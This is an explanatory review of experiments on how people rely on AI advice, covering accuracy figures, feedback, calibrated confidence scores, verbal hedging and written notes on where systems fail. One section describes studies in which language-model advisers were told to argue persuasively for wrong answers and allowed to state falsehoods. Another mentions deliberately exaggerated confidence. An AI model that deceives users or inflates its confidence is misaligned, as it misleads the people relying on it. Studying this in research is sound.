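Twenty cases are a short record for judging a system's accuracy. A system that is right 80 percent of the time will score 70 percent or lower in about one run of 20 in five, and 90 percent or higher about as often. A doctor who judges her software by its first 20 images could therefore be quite wrong about its accuracy. Yin and colleagues warn that people who trust their own experience over the stated accuracy may come to distrust an accurate model. They also see a benefit in relying on experience, because a user's own cases may differ from the test cases, which would make the stated figure misleading.

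### Why an overall score doesn't improve the choice

An accuracy figure can change how often people follow a system without helping them choose when to follow it. Suppose a participant alone judges 60 of 100 dates correctly, the model judges 80 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 44 dates, and the model is right on 32 of those and she is right on 12.

| What she does when they disagree | Number of switches | Right out of 100 |
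|---|---|---|
| Switches 30% of the time, at random | 13 | 66 |
| Switches half the time, at random | 22 | 70 |
| Always switches | 44 | 80 |
| Switches half the time, only where the model is right | 22 | 82 |

Reading a higher figure may move her from the first row to the second or third. It can't get her to the fourth, because the figure is the same for every date and so can't help her choose which dates to switch on. If the figure is wrong, following it does harm. With a model that is actually right only 55 percent of the time, switching in half of the disagreements instead of 30 percent would lower her score slightly, from 58.5 to 57.5.

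The speed dating experiments can't show whether people are good at choosing when to follow a model, because participants hardly needed to choose. In the first half of Yin and colleagues' first experiment, only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model. Nearly all the others would have improved by copying it every time, so any stated accuracy that made them follow it more was likely to help. The agreement and switching rates in these experiments also don't show whether a choice was good. A doctor who reads some images better than her software and others worse has a harder problem, because she has to judge when to follow it.

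She also has more at stake and more time to learn than the participants did. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, half the participants finished within about 17 minutes, and the most anyone could lose through bad predictions was a one-dollar bonus. Both teams caution against applying their results to experts or high-stakes decisions. Yin and colleagues single out how long people take to notice that a system performs worse in use than in its tests, which one short session can't show.

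### Language model advisers, with and without feedback

Unlike a speed-dating model that only answers yes or no, a chatbot can argue for its answer. The preprint *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to such an adviser as it builds up a good or bad record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and participants got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

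The first four conversations established the adviser's record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

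The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make false statements. Its accuracy record was therefore artificial. An ordinary chatbot makes most of its mistakes on questions that are hard for it, whereas this one argued for wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. Participants knew only that "the advisor may not always be correct".

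In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the last question, 95 percent followed the adviser that had always been right, 80 percent followed the one that had been right half the time, and 61 percent followed the one that had been wrong all four times before. Participants had noticed the difference in quality. One reason most still followed the worst adviser is that the researchers chose a question on which each participant had been unsure. They estimate that about 40 percent would have switched by chance.

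The sample was also small, with 123 psychology students split into groups of 42, 44 and 37. It was large enough to establish the gap between the best and the worst adviser, but not to show that students followed the middle one more or less often than either of them.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback. The gap disappeared, with 90, 88 and 89 percent following the three advisers on the last question. The students rated the adviser that was always right as making fewer errors than the other two, so they had some sense of its quality, but this didn't affect whether they followed its advice.

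The researchers had run those two experiments at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed. In Experiment 3 the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder. The last question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had conversations as before, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The table gives the share who accepted the wrong answer on the last question.

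| | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students in conversation followed the good adviser about three times as often as the bad one. Without feedback, they followed the bad one more often (48 percent versus 38 percent), but with 97 students in the two groups, that difference could easily be chance.

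Every percentage in the table is a rate of mistakes, because all of these students had started with the right answer. Students who had feedback and an adviser with a perfect record made mistakes most often. They had learned, correctly, that the adviser had been right four times out of four, and two thirds of them then followed its advice and gave up an answer they had been nearly certain of. Feedback had matched their trust to the adviser's record, but it didn't protect them when the adviser's next answer was wrong. A published accuracy score has the same weakness.

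Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these advisers starts high and falls when people see errors, instead of building up gradually. Their first two experiments support this, since students without feedback followed every adviser almost as readily as students with feedback followed the perfect one. The third supports this less clearly, because students followed the perfect adviser more often with feedback than without it (67 percent versus 38 percent), so a good record may build trust as well.

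Students without feedback had some ability to tell good arguments from bad. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. With one-line hints, students were no more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one, which suggests that the students given arguments were judging them. But resisting one bad argument didn't make students warier of the next.

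People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also depended on how confident they already were. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments and estimated that right answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over wrong ones among people who had been 90 percent confident in their own answer. Among people who had been 50 percent confident, the advantage was about one point. People were therefore worst at spotting bad advice when they were unsure and had most reason to seek advice.

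The artificial advisers may have made the results look better or worse than they would with an ordinary chatbot. The model was probably more persuasive than a chatbot that is simply mistaken, because it was instructed to win the argument. But it gave up its assigned position in about 8 percent of the conversations in Experiment 3, almost always when that position was false, and some students kept their right answer only because the adviser conceded. Five short conversations also can't show what happens to someone who consults the same chatbot every day for a year.

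Quick, clear feedback like that in Experiment 1 is probably rare outside the laboratory. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things. A published accuracy figure might be most useful in these cases, because people respond to one even before they have seen a system perform. But Jones and colleagues didn't give participants such a figure, so their experiments don't show whether a low one would make people resist a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

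### Do people abandon algorithms after seeing them err?

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicts better than people do. They called this algorithm aversion. The students studied by Dzindolet and colleagues had similarly come to distrust reliable aids. If this were the usual reaction, showing people a system's errors would often lead them to abandon one they would do better to follow.

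Later experiments suggest that people's response to a model's accuracy depends on what else they see. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, every group agreed with the model more often after learning that it had been wrong about a fifth of the dates, even people who had read that it was 95 percent accurate. The screen that showed the model's score also showed participants their own, which was nearly always worse. The researchers compared several explanations and found the best support for the idea that people weigh the model's observed accuracy against their own. They suggest asking people to make some predictions unaided before they use a system, so that they learn how good they are at the task.

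The one exception was people who had read that the model was 90 percent accurate and then saw it score 55 percent. They did not follow it more, even when they had scored below 55 percent themselves. A large gap between claimed and observed accuracy may put people off a system that is still more accurate than they are.

Two features of the experiment may have kept participants from becoming averse to the model. They saw a total at the end of 20 dates and never learned which predictions had been wrong. They also had the final say over every answer, and Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its predictions. The level of accuracy matters too. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Yu and colleagues in which trust grew with use if a system was right at least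 70 percent of the time and shrank if it was less accurate.

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared machine and human advisers with the same record. The researchers recruited American adults online and paired each decision-maker with an adviser, either another participant or GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. Both kinds of adviser had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The adviser had been right on all of the first four questions or on half of them, and decision-makers always received feedback. On the last question, 90 percent followed the language model if its record was perfect and 55 percent if it was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent.

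A mixed record thus reduced participants' reliance on the language model far more than their reliance on a person, as algorithm aversion would predict. But they still followed the model at least as often as a human with the same record. The drop was also reasonable, because an adviser that is right half the time on two-choice questions is no better than a coin toss.

The participants also probably weren't reacting to whether the adviser was a machine. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of adviser they had, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI system. The language model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. When arguing for a correct answer, the model rarely said anything false, while human advisers made false statements in about a third of such conversations. People may have given the human advisers little credit for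 a perfect record because their explanations were poor even when their answers were right.

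## Experiments on showing confidence in each answer

A confidence score, unlike an overall test result, can differ from one image to the next, so it could help the doctor choose which marks to follow. It helps only if the scores are accurate and she reads the low-confidence images better than the software does.

### What makes a confidence score calibrated

A score is calibrated if about 80 percent of the outputs given 80 percent are correct, and likewise for every other value. To check this, engineers sort past outputs into groups with similar scores, called bins, and compare each bin's average score with the share of its outputs that were correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

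ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of outputs, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that were correct, and conf_b is their average score. The ECE is the average gap between score and accuracy across the bins, with fuller bins counting for more. Suppose the X-ray software has marked 100 images.

| Score | Outputs | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Adds to ECE |
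|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 |
| All | 100 | 79 | 79% | | 6.5 points |

The ECE doesn't measure whether confidence scores are too high or too low. This software's scores are too high on average, at 83.5 percent when 79 percent of its answers are correct, but its lowest scores are too low.

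A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a constant score equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. If the software attached 79 percent to all 100 marks, the doctor would have only the overall test result she started with. She needs scores that are higher on correct marks than on wrong ones.

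The area under the curve (AUC) is also reported because it measures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A constant score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The scores in the table have an AUC of about 0.67, so they are less calibrated than the constant score but more useful.

### Better calibrated trust, same accuracy

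*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether people use confidence scores well. The study recruited 72 people online. In each case, participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status. They predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and a model's. They practised on 20 cases and then did 40 more, with feedback throughout.

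Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these confidence scores were well calibrated, and they drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50 and 100 percent.

Participants who saw no confidence scores chose the model's prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw scores chose it more often when the model's confidence was above 80 percent. Scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand over a case before seeing the model's prediction. Participants who saw scores therefore trusted the model more in cases where it was more reliable, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of participants who saw none.

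Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model found the same cases hard. Participants alone were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent, and participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. When they responded to a low score by relying on their own judgement, that judgement was therefore no better than the model's. On high-confidence cases they mostly agreed with the model already, so showing the score could help little.

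An example with two people, each right 65 percent of the time on their own, shows how much this matters. Its overall averages match the experiment, but the split between high and low confidence is invented.

| 100 cases | Model | Person with the same weak spots | Person with different weak spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone, high-confidence cases (50) | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Right alone, low-confidence cases (50) | 60% | 55% | 75% |
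| Right alone, all cases | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| Follows the model in half of disagreements, at random | | 70% | 70% |
| Follows the model only when its confidence is high | | 72.5% | 82.5% |

Using the score raises the second person's accuracy by 12.5 points and the first person's by only 2.5. The first person would do better if she ignored the score and always followed the model, because she would then be right 75 percent of the time.

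Shared errors also limit how many cases a person could get right by always choosing the better of the two answers. The model is wrong on 20 of the 50 low-confidence cases. If the first person is wrong on all 20 as well, she can get at most 30 right. If her errors are unrelated to the model's, she is right on 11 of the 20, and perfect choices would get 41 right.

The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by removing marital status, the most informative fact, from the model and telling them so. This made no detectable difference to how often they followed the model. But the weaker model was only one percentage point less accurate in tests (83 percent against 84), so knowing marital status gave participants little to add. With nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could also have been too small to detect an improvement of a few points.

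### When the scores are wrong

Participants in that experiment saw accurate confidence scores. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied inaccurate ones. They asked 126 people to identify whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from a simulated AI system. The system was right 70 percent of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group. Without advice, people got about 65 percent right.

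Participants completed ten practice photos without feedback, answered questions about the system, and then did 30 more photos. A second experiment involved another 126 people. During practice, the researchers told them whether the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on each photo and on overall accuracy.

| System's average confidence | Noticed the error, no help | Noticed the error, with help | Accuracy gained from advice, no help | Accuracy gained from advice, with help |
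|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (about right) | | | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

When the confidence scores were ten points off, people lost nearly half the benefit of the advice, and most of them never noticed. Compared with people using the calibrated system, those using the overconfident one accepted more wrong advice, and those using the underconfident one rejected more correct advice.

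The warning and feedback helped people notice the problem but not correct for it. With the overconfident system, they accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and the small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. They also came to distrust the system's predictions, although these were as accurate as before. Participants appear to have lowered their trust in the whole system instead of adjusting its confidence scores, as someone could do by subtracting ten from scores known to be ten points too high.

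The wording may have contributed to this. The researchers explained overconfidence with the example of a system that shows 90 percent confidence but is right 70 percent of the time, which is twice the gap participants faced. The help also combined a warning with feedback, so the experiment can't show what either would have done alone.

Confidence scores can be especially misleading on cases unlike those a system was trained on. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* that an ordinary image classifier assigns every picture to one of the categories it was trained on. One trained on cats and dogs may therefore label a squirrel a dog with high confidence. Newer classifiers can flag such pictures as doubtful. In the researchers' experiment, 130 people monitored a classifier that marked all its errors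 as low confidence. Those who saw errors on unfamiliar animals felt they understood the system better than those who saw it confuse cats and dogs, but they were no more willing to rely on it and corrected fewer errors.

### How strongly people follow expressed confidence

The influence of a confident answer is clearest when confidence does not match correctness. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a scripted AI system that was right on ten of them. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw the system's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own.

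On eight puzzles, the system showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and its advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles the confidence labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only two points. When the system gave a right answer with low confidence to someone who had started with a wrong one, the odds that they rejected it were about six times the odds that they accepted it. When it showed high confidence, the odds of rejection were about half the odds of acceptance.

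Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label calibrated, but they don't mean calibration in the usual sense. When a calibrated system gives 80 percent confidence, it is still wrong one time in five, and they would count those errors as miscalibrated. They compare cases where the score was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one with cases where it was the reverse. Even a perfectly calibrated system produces both, so its users will sometimes follow a confident mistake. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

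Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibrating a model changes how people act on its forecasts. In one task, 150 people saw a forecast chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. Calibration cut the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.9 to 0.8 points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It had no clear effect on trust ratings or on how closely people's actions followed the forecasts.

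The second result is less surprising than it looks because the researchers measured the correlation between forecasts and actions, which shows whether people act more firmly as the stated chance rises. Adding ten points to every forecast could lead more people to cancel without changing that correlation. Their measure could therefore miss the kind of harm that Li and colleagues found.

What did strengthen the correlation was adjusting the calibrated forecasts for the way people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, describes the perceived probability w(p) of a stated probability p as

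w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Earlier researchers had estimated γ at 0.71 for Americans. At that value, a stated 90 percent feels like about 79 percent, and a stated 10 percent feels like about 17 percent. Nizri and colleagues therefore displayed roughly 90 percent when the true figure was 79 percent. People's actions then followed the forecasts more closely, though the experiment didn't establish that the actions were better.

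Fregosi and colleagues describe a related experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions with a system that exaggerated its confidence. Exaggeration could help people who otherwise give good advice too little weight. But the displayed confidence is then deliberately false, and a user who takes it literally will follow the system too often. Li and colleagues warn that a company could use the same method to steer people towards choices that harm them.

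### Confidence expressed in words

A language model doesn't usually show a confidence score beside its answer, so the reader has to judge from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. But the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its internal confidence. On a multiple-choice question, for example, they can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.

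In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' impressions. In the first experiment, 122 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60, not far above chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

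In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, each beginning with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Their confidence closely followed these statements. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then selected the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated than with the original explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing responses, so no reader used a model that hedged appropriately throughout.

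Participants given multiple-choice questions also chose an answer themselves. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence improved their estimates but again did not make their answers more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer, but most lacked the knowledge to choose a better one. Participants agreed with the model in 82 percent of responses. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

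Hedging can also influence people's reliance on an answer much more than the underlying doubt justifies. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it.

| Wording before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
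| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the difference between 4 and 96 percent is not. People relied on the plain "I would answer it's" as often as on "fairly sure", so an answer without a hedge may seem confident. If a model writes "I'm not sure" whenever its answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, readers may discard many correct answers.

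### How accurate language models' stated confidence is

Users can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models, none newer than 2025, on questions ranging from science trivia to law school logic problems. The models gave an average confidence of 88 percent and were right 79 percent of the time.

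That average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on hard tests, such as the logic problems, and mostly underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long found this pattern in people. It arises when confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. Subtracting nine points from every score would therefore make the scores on easy questions worse.

Michael and colleagues also built a test whose difficulty they could control. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guessed the age at which that person would die and estimated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculated the true chance from US government life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34 percent, while the true chance was about 10 percent. Models marketed as reasoning models did much better overall, with an average expected calibration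 error (ECE) of 3.7 points, against 15 for the others.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions are deliberately unanswerable for anyone who wasn't there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The benchmark rates 15 models by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options while stating 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

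Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was one of the newest, so a recent release date does not guarantee good confidence scores. Results may differ for models released since.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score can come partly from knowing the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 percent of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 percent confidence in every answer. It scored 0.103, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right only 70.5 percent of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating that figure throughout. That person scored 0.105, which suggests a much better sense than Gemini's of which answers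 were wrong, though one volunteer's result can't be generalized to other people.

Models may have better information about whether their answers are right than their stated confidence shows. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that stated confidence depends on an almost unrelated pattern of activity. Adjusting the stated number to match the internal signal greatly reduced calibration error. Even with good calibration, it would still be hard to tell which individual answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model with well-calibrated scores has to withhold over half its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent.

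### What the person has to fall back on

Even if the doctor has calibrated scores, she might not act on them. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, the scores changed what people believed about a prediction but did not reliably change whether they followed it. If she does use the scores, she has to compare each one with her own chance of reading that image correctly, so she also needs a calibrated estimate of her own ability.

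Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, found that people whose confidence in their own predictions didn't match their accuracy relied on an AI system less appropriately. The researchers tried three remedies: asking people to consider why they might be wrong, asking them to treat each prediction as a bet, and giving them feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Considering why they might be wrong and receiving feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, though people found the former more demanding.

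When Ma and colleagues then had people work with an AI system, those with better calibrated self-confidence performed better and rejected less right advice, but they accepted as much wrong advice as before. A doctor who learns that she is worse at portable images than she thought has good reason to follow the software more often, but this doesn't help her see when the software is wrong. She also needs evidence the software lacks, such as a second image or the patient's history, and the skill to use it.

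## Experiments on telling people where a system fails

A developer or hospital can also tell the doctor where the software fails, for example on images from portable machines. She can learn this once and apply it to every image of that kind. Human factors researchers were testing statements about where a system fails more than twenty years ago, on people who worked with automated equipment.

### Operators who know when an aid is unreliable

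Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, had air traffic controllers watch a simulation for conflicts (pairs of aircraft at risk of coming too close) with the help of an automated tool. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group of controllers learned this in a short training session beforehand.

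The trained controllers trusted the tool less in free flight, as Masalonis had expected, but they performed no better overall. They caught more real conflicts but also reported more that did not exist. The training had made them more willing to report a conflict but no better at telling real ones from false ones. Such training can still be worthwhile when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with aircraft.

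The trained controllers also reported accepting the tool's judgements without question more often overall, which was mostly right. Acceptance was related to trust in the tool only among the untrained controllers, perhaps because the trained ones were going by the situation instead of a general feeling about the tool.

In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found a clearer benefit for people who monitor automation for failures. People do this badly when the automation is consistently highly reliable, because they stop looking. Under these conditions, participants who knew how reliability depended on the context detected significantly more failures than participants in earlier experiments who did not. They seem to have divided their attention more efficiently because they understood the automation better.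 This eases the problem that Bainbridge described, since a person who can't watch a display closely for hours may still watch it closely at the right times. However, other differences between the new and earlier experiments may account for some of the improvement.

Information about failures may be most useful to people who are short of time. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) asked 16 volunteers to reroute aircraft around severe weather. Software recommended one or more routes, and participants could compare each route's likely results before choosing. The researchers used two side tasks to vary the workload. Half the participants received extra training on how the software produced its recommendations and when to trust them.

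When the workload was low, both groups performed about equally well, because everyone had time to look for a better route if the software had recommended a poor one. When the workload was high, the trained participants did better. The training made no difference in scenarios without the software, so it had not simply made people better at choosing routes. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because each group had only eight people and none had experience of the job.

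### Failures that follow a simple rule

A controller can learn a one-sentence description of free flight, but many AI systems fail in less orderly ways. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) report in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues found people work most easily with a system whose errors are simple to define and predictable.

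A doctor can do better with a less accurate program if she knows where it fails. Suppose one X-ray program is right on every image from a fixed machine and wrong on every image from a portable one, and portable images make up 10 percent of the total, so the program is 90 percent accurate. If the doctor reads portable images correctly 80 percent of the time, she can reach 98 percent by ignoring the program on those images. Suppose a second program is 92 percent accurate, but its errors follow no pattern she can see. She can't tell which of its outputs to reject, so if she is less accurate than the program on every kind of image, she can do no better than follow it and get 92 percent.

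A rule for when a program is wrong can be too complicated to use even if it has no exceptions. A doctor will struggle to apply "wrong on portable images of patients over 70 with a pacemaker, unless the image is bright". A simple rule, such as "wrong on portable images", is also less useful if it has many exceptions. A doctor who ignores the program on every portable image loses its correct answers on those images, as she would if the program were blocked from reading them.

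In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe their earlier experiment in which participants saw examples from groups of cases where a simulated system did much worse or much better than people. Only half of the participants accurately described the groups in their own words. Those who did performed significantly better on the task, although they may have been more capable to begin with. This is a reason to give users written descriptions of such groups instead of expecting them to work these out from examples.

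Cabrera and colleagues set three requirements for a written description of a system's failures. It should help a person decide whether to override the system and what to answer instead. It should be short and easy to remember, because Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that people who see more of a model's inner workings can become worse at noticing its mistakes. And it should cover only failures that are common or serious, because people start to ignore messages that appear all the time.

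### Notes attached to the weak cases

Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions with 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person did one of three tasks, each with a simulated AI system that did badly on two groups of cases.

| Task | System is right 40% of the time | System is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Is this hotel review genuine or fake? | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
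| Which of ten landscapes does this satellite image show? | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Which of ten bird species is this? | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Each participant judged 30 cases. Twenty came from the whole range, and the system was right on 19 of them. The other ten came from the two groups where the system was weak, and it was right on two of the five from the first group and one of the five from the second. A third of the participants worked without the system. Another third saw its answers, and the rest also saw a note on each of the ten weak cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Everyone who used the system read that it was 90 percent accurate, although it was right on 73 percent of these 30 cases.

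People who saw the system's answers with notes were more accurate than people without the system in two of the three tasks, by 6 to 22 percentage points for hotel reviews and 0 to 16 for birds (95 percent confidence intervals). People who saw the answers without notes had no significant advantage in any task. However, the direct test of the notes is to compare the two groups that saw answers, and the overall difference between them was not significant in any task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of a few points.

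The woodpecker results are the best evidence that notes can help. People who saw the system's answers without notes identified these birds less accurately than people who worked alone, because they followed the system when it confused the two species. People who saw the answers with notes did significantly better than those who saw the answers alone.

Notes on where the system fails are of little help with the satellite images. People working alone were right about 90 percent of the time, far more often than the system, and could see for themselves that it had mistaken a golf course for a meadow.

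With the hotel reviews, notes did not improve participants' accuracy on the reviews that carried them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the system was probably wrong but not whether to override it. People working alone got only about 56 percent of reviews right, so their own judgement was a poor substitute. But they could have used the notes without being able to spot fakes, because there are only two possible answers. If the system is right 20 percent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who reversed every answer that carried a note and followed the system on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87 percent, while participants averaged less than the 73 percent the system scored by itself.

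The reversal trick also shows that the simulated system was artificial. A developer who found that a yes-or-no system was right only one time in five on some kind of case could reverse its answers before anyone saw them. Real weak spots in such systems are more likely to leave accuracy near or above chance, so people need some ability of their own to use the warning.

The larger gain with hotel reviews came from the 20 ordinary ones, which carried no notes. On these, people in the group given notes scored 10 to 31 points higher than people working alone, and people who saw only the system's answers scored 3 to 24 points higher than people working alone. Cabrera and colleagues think that when notes account for most of a system's errors, the system looks more reliable on everything else, so people follow it more. The trained air traffic controllers had likewise reported accepting more of their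 tool's judgements. But the hotel review experiment did not establish that, among people who saw the system's answers, those with notes did better on the ordinary reviews than those without, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is correct, an incomplete list of weak spots could do harm, because a doctor may take the absence of a note as a reason to follow the software on untested cases.

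In the reviews task, people with notes started out about as accurate as people who saw only the system's answers, then improved by roughly 0.6 points with each review. In the satellite task, people with notes did better than the others at the start, but the people working alone had caught up by the end. Cabrera and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons and present them as ideas for further studies. The notes made no detectable difference to how much participants said they trusted the system, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again, even where the notes changed people's answers.

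Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers cannot always remove a known weak spot, because retraining a model to fix one failure often causes others, and the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find. An update that changes where the model fails can also make users worse off, because they keep following the rule they learned for the old version. Developers can update an on-screen note along with the software, but a doctor who has memorised a rule has to unlearn it.

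### Finding weak spots and teaching them

Cabrera and colleagues could write accurate notes because they had built the failures into a simulated system. With a real system, someone has to find the failures first. Mozannar and colleagues developed IntegrAI, a method that finds groups of cases, describes them in words and teaches people what to do with each.

The researchers first record how participants judge cases, some alone and some with the system's advice but without any lessons. For each case, the researchers then know the correct answer, the system's answer, what a person answers unaided and whether people tend to use the advice.

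A computer program turns each case into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places similar cases close together. For images, the researchers used a model called CLIP, which gives pictures and sentences positions in the same space, so that a photo of a highway at night lies near the words "highway at night". The algorithm then searches this space for regions where people would do better to change their habits. A region has a centre and a radius, and the algorithm can also give more weight to some of the numbers than to others. Each region has one instruction, either to use the AI system's answer or to ignore it. The algorithm scores a region N by its gain:

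G(N) = Σ [error from habit − error from rule]

The sum covers all cases in the region, counting each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0. Suppose a region contains 100 portable X-ray images, of which the software gets 60 right and the doctor alone gets 80 right. If her habit is to follow the software, she makes 40 errors, while the rule "ignore the software here" would reduce them to 20, a gain of 20. If she already ignores it half the time at random, she makes 30 errors and the gain is only 10. If she always ignores it, the gain is zero. The algorithm therefore searches for regions where changing her habit would prevent the most errors, which may not be where the software is weakest.

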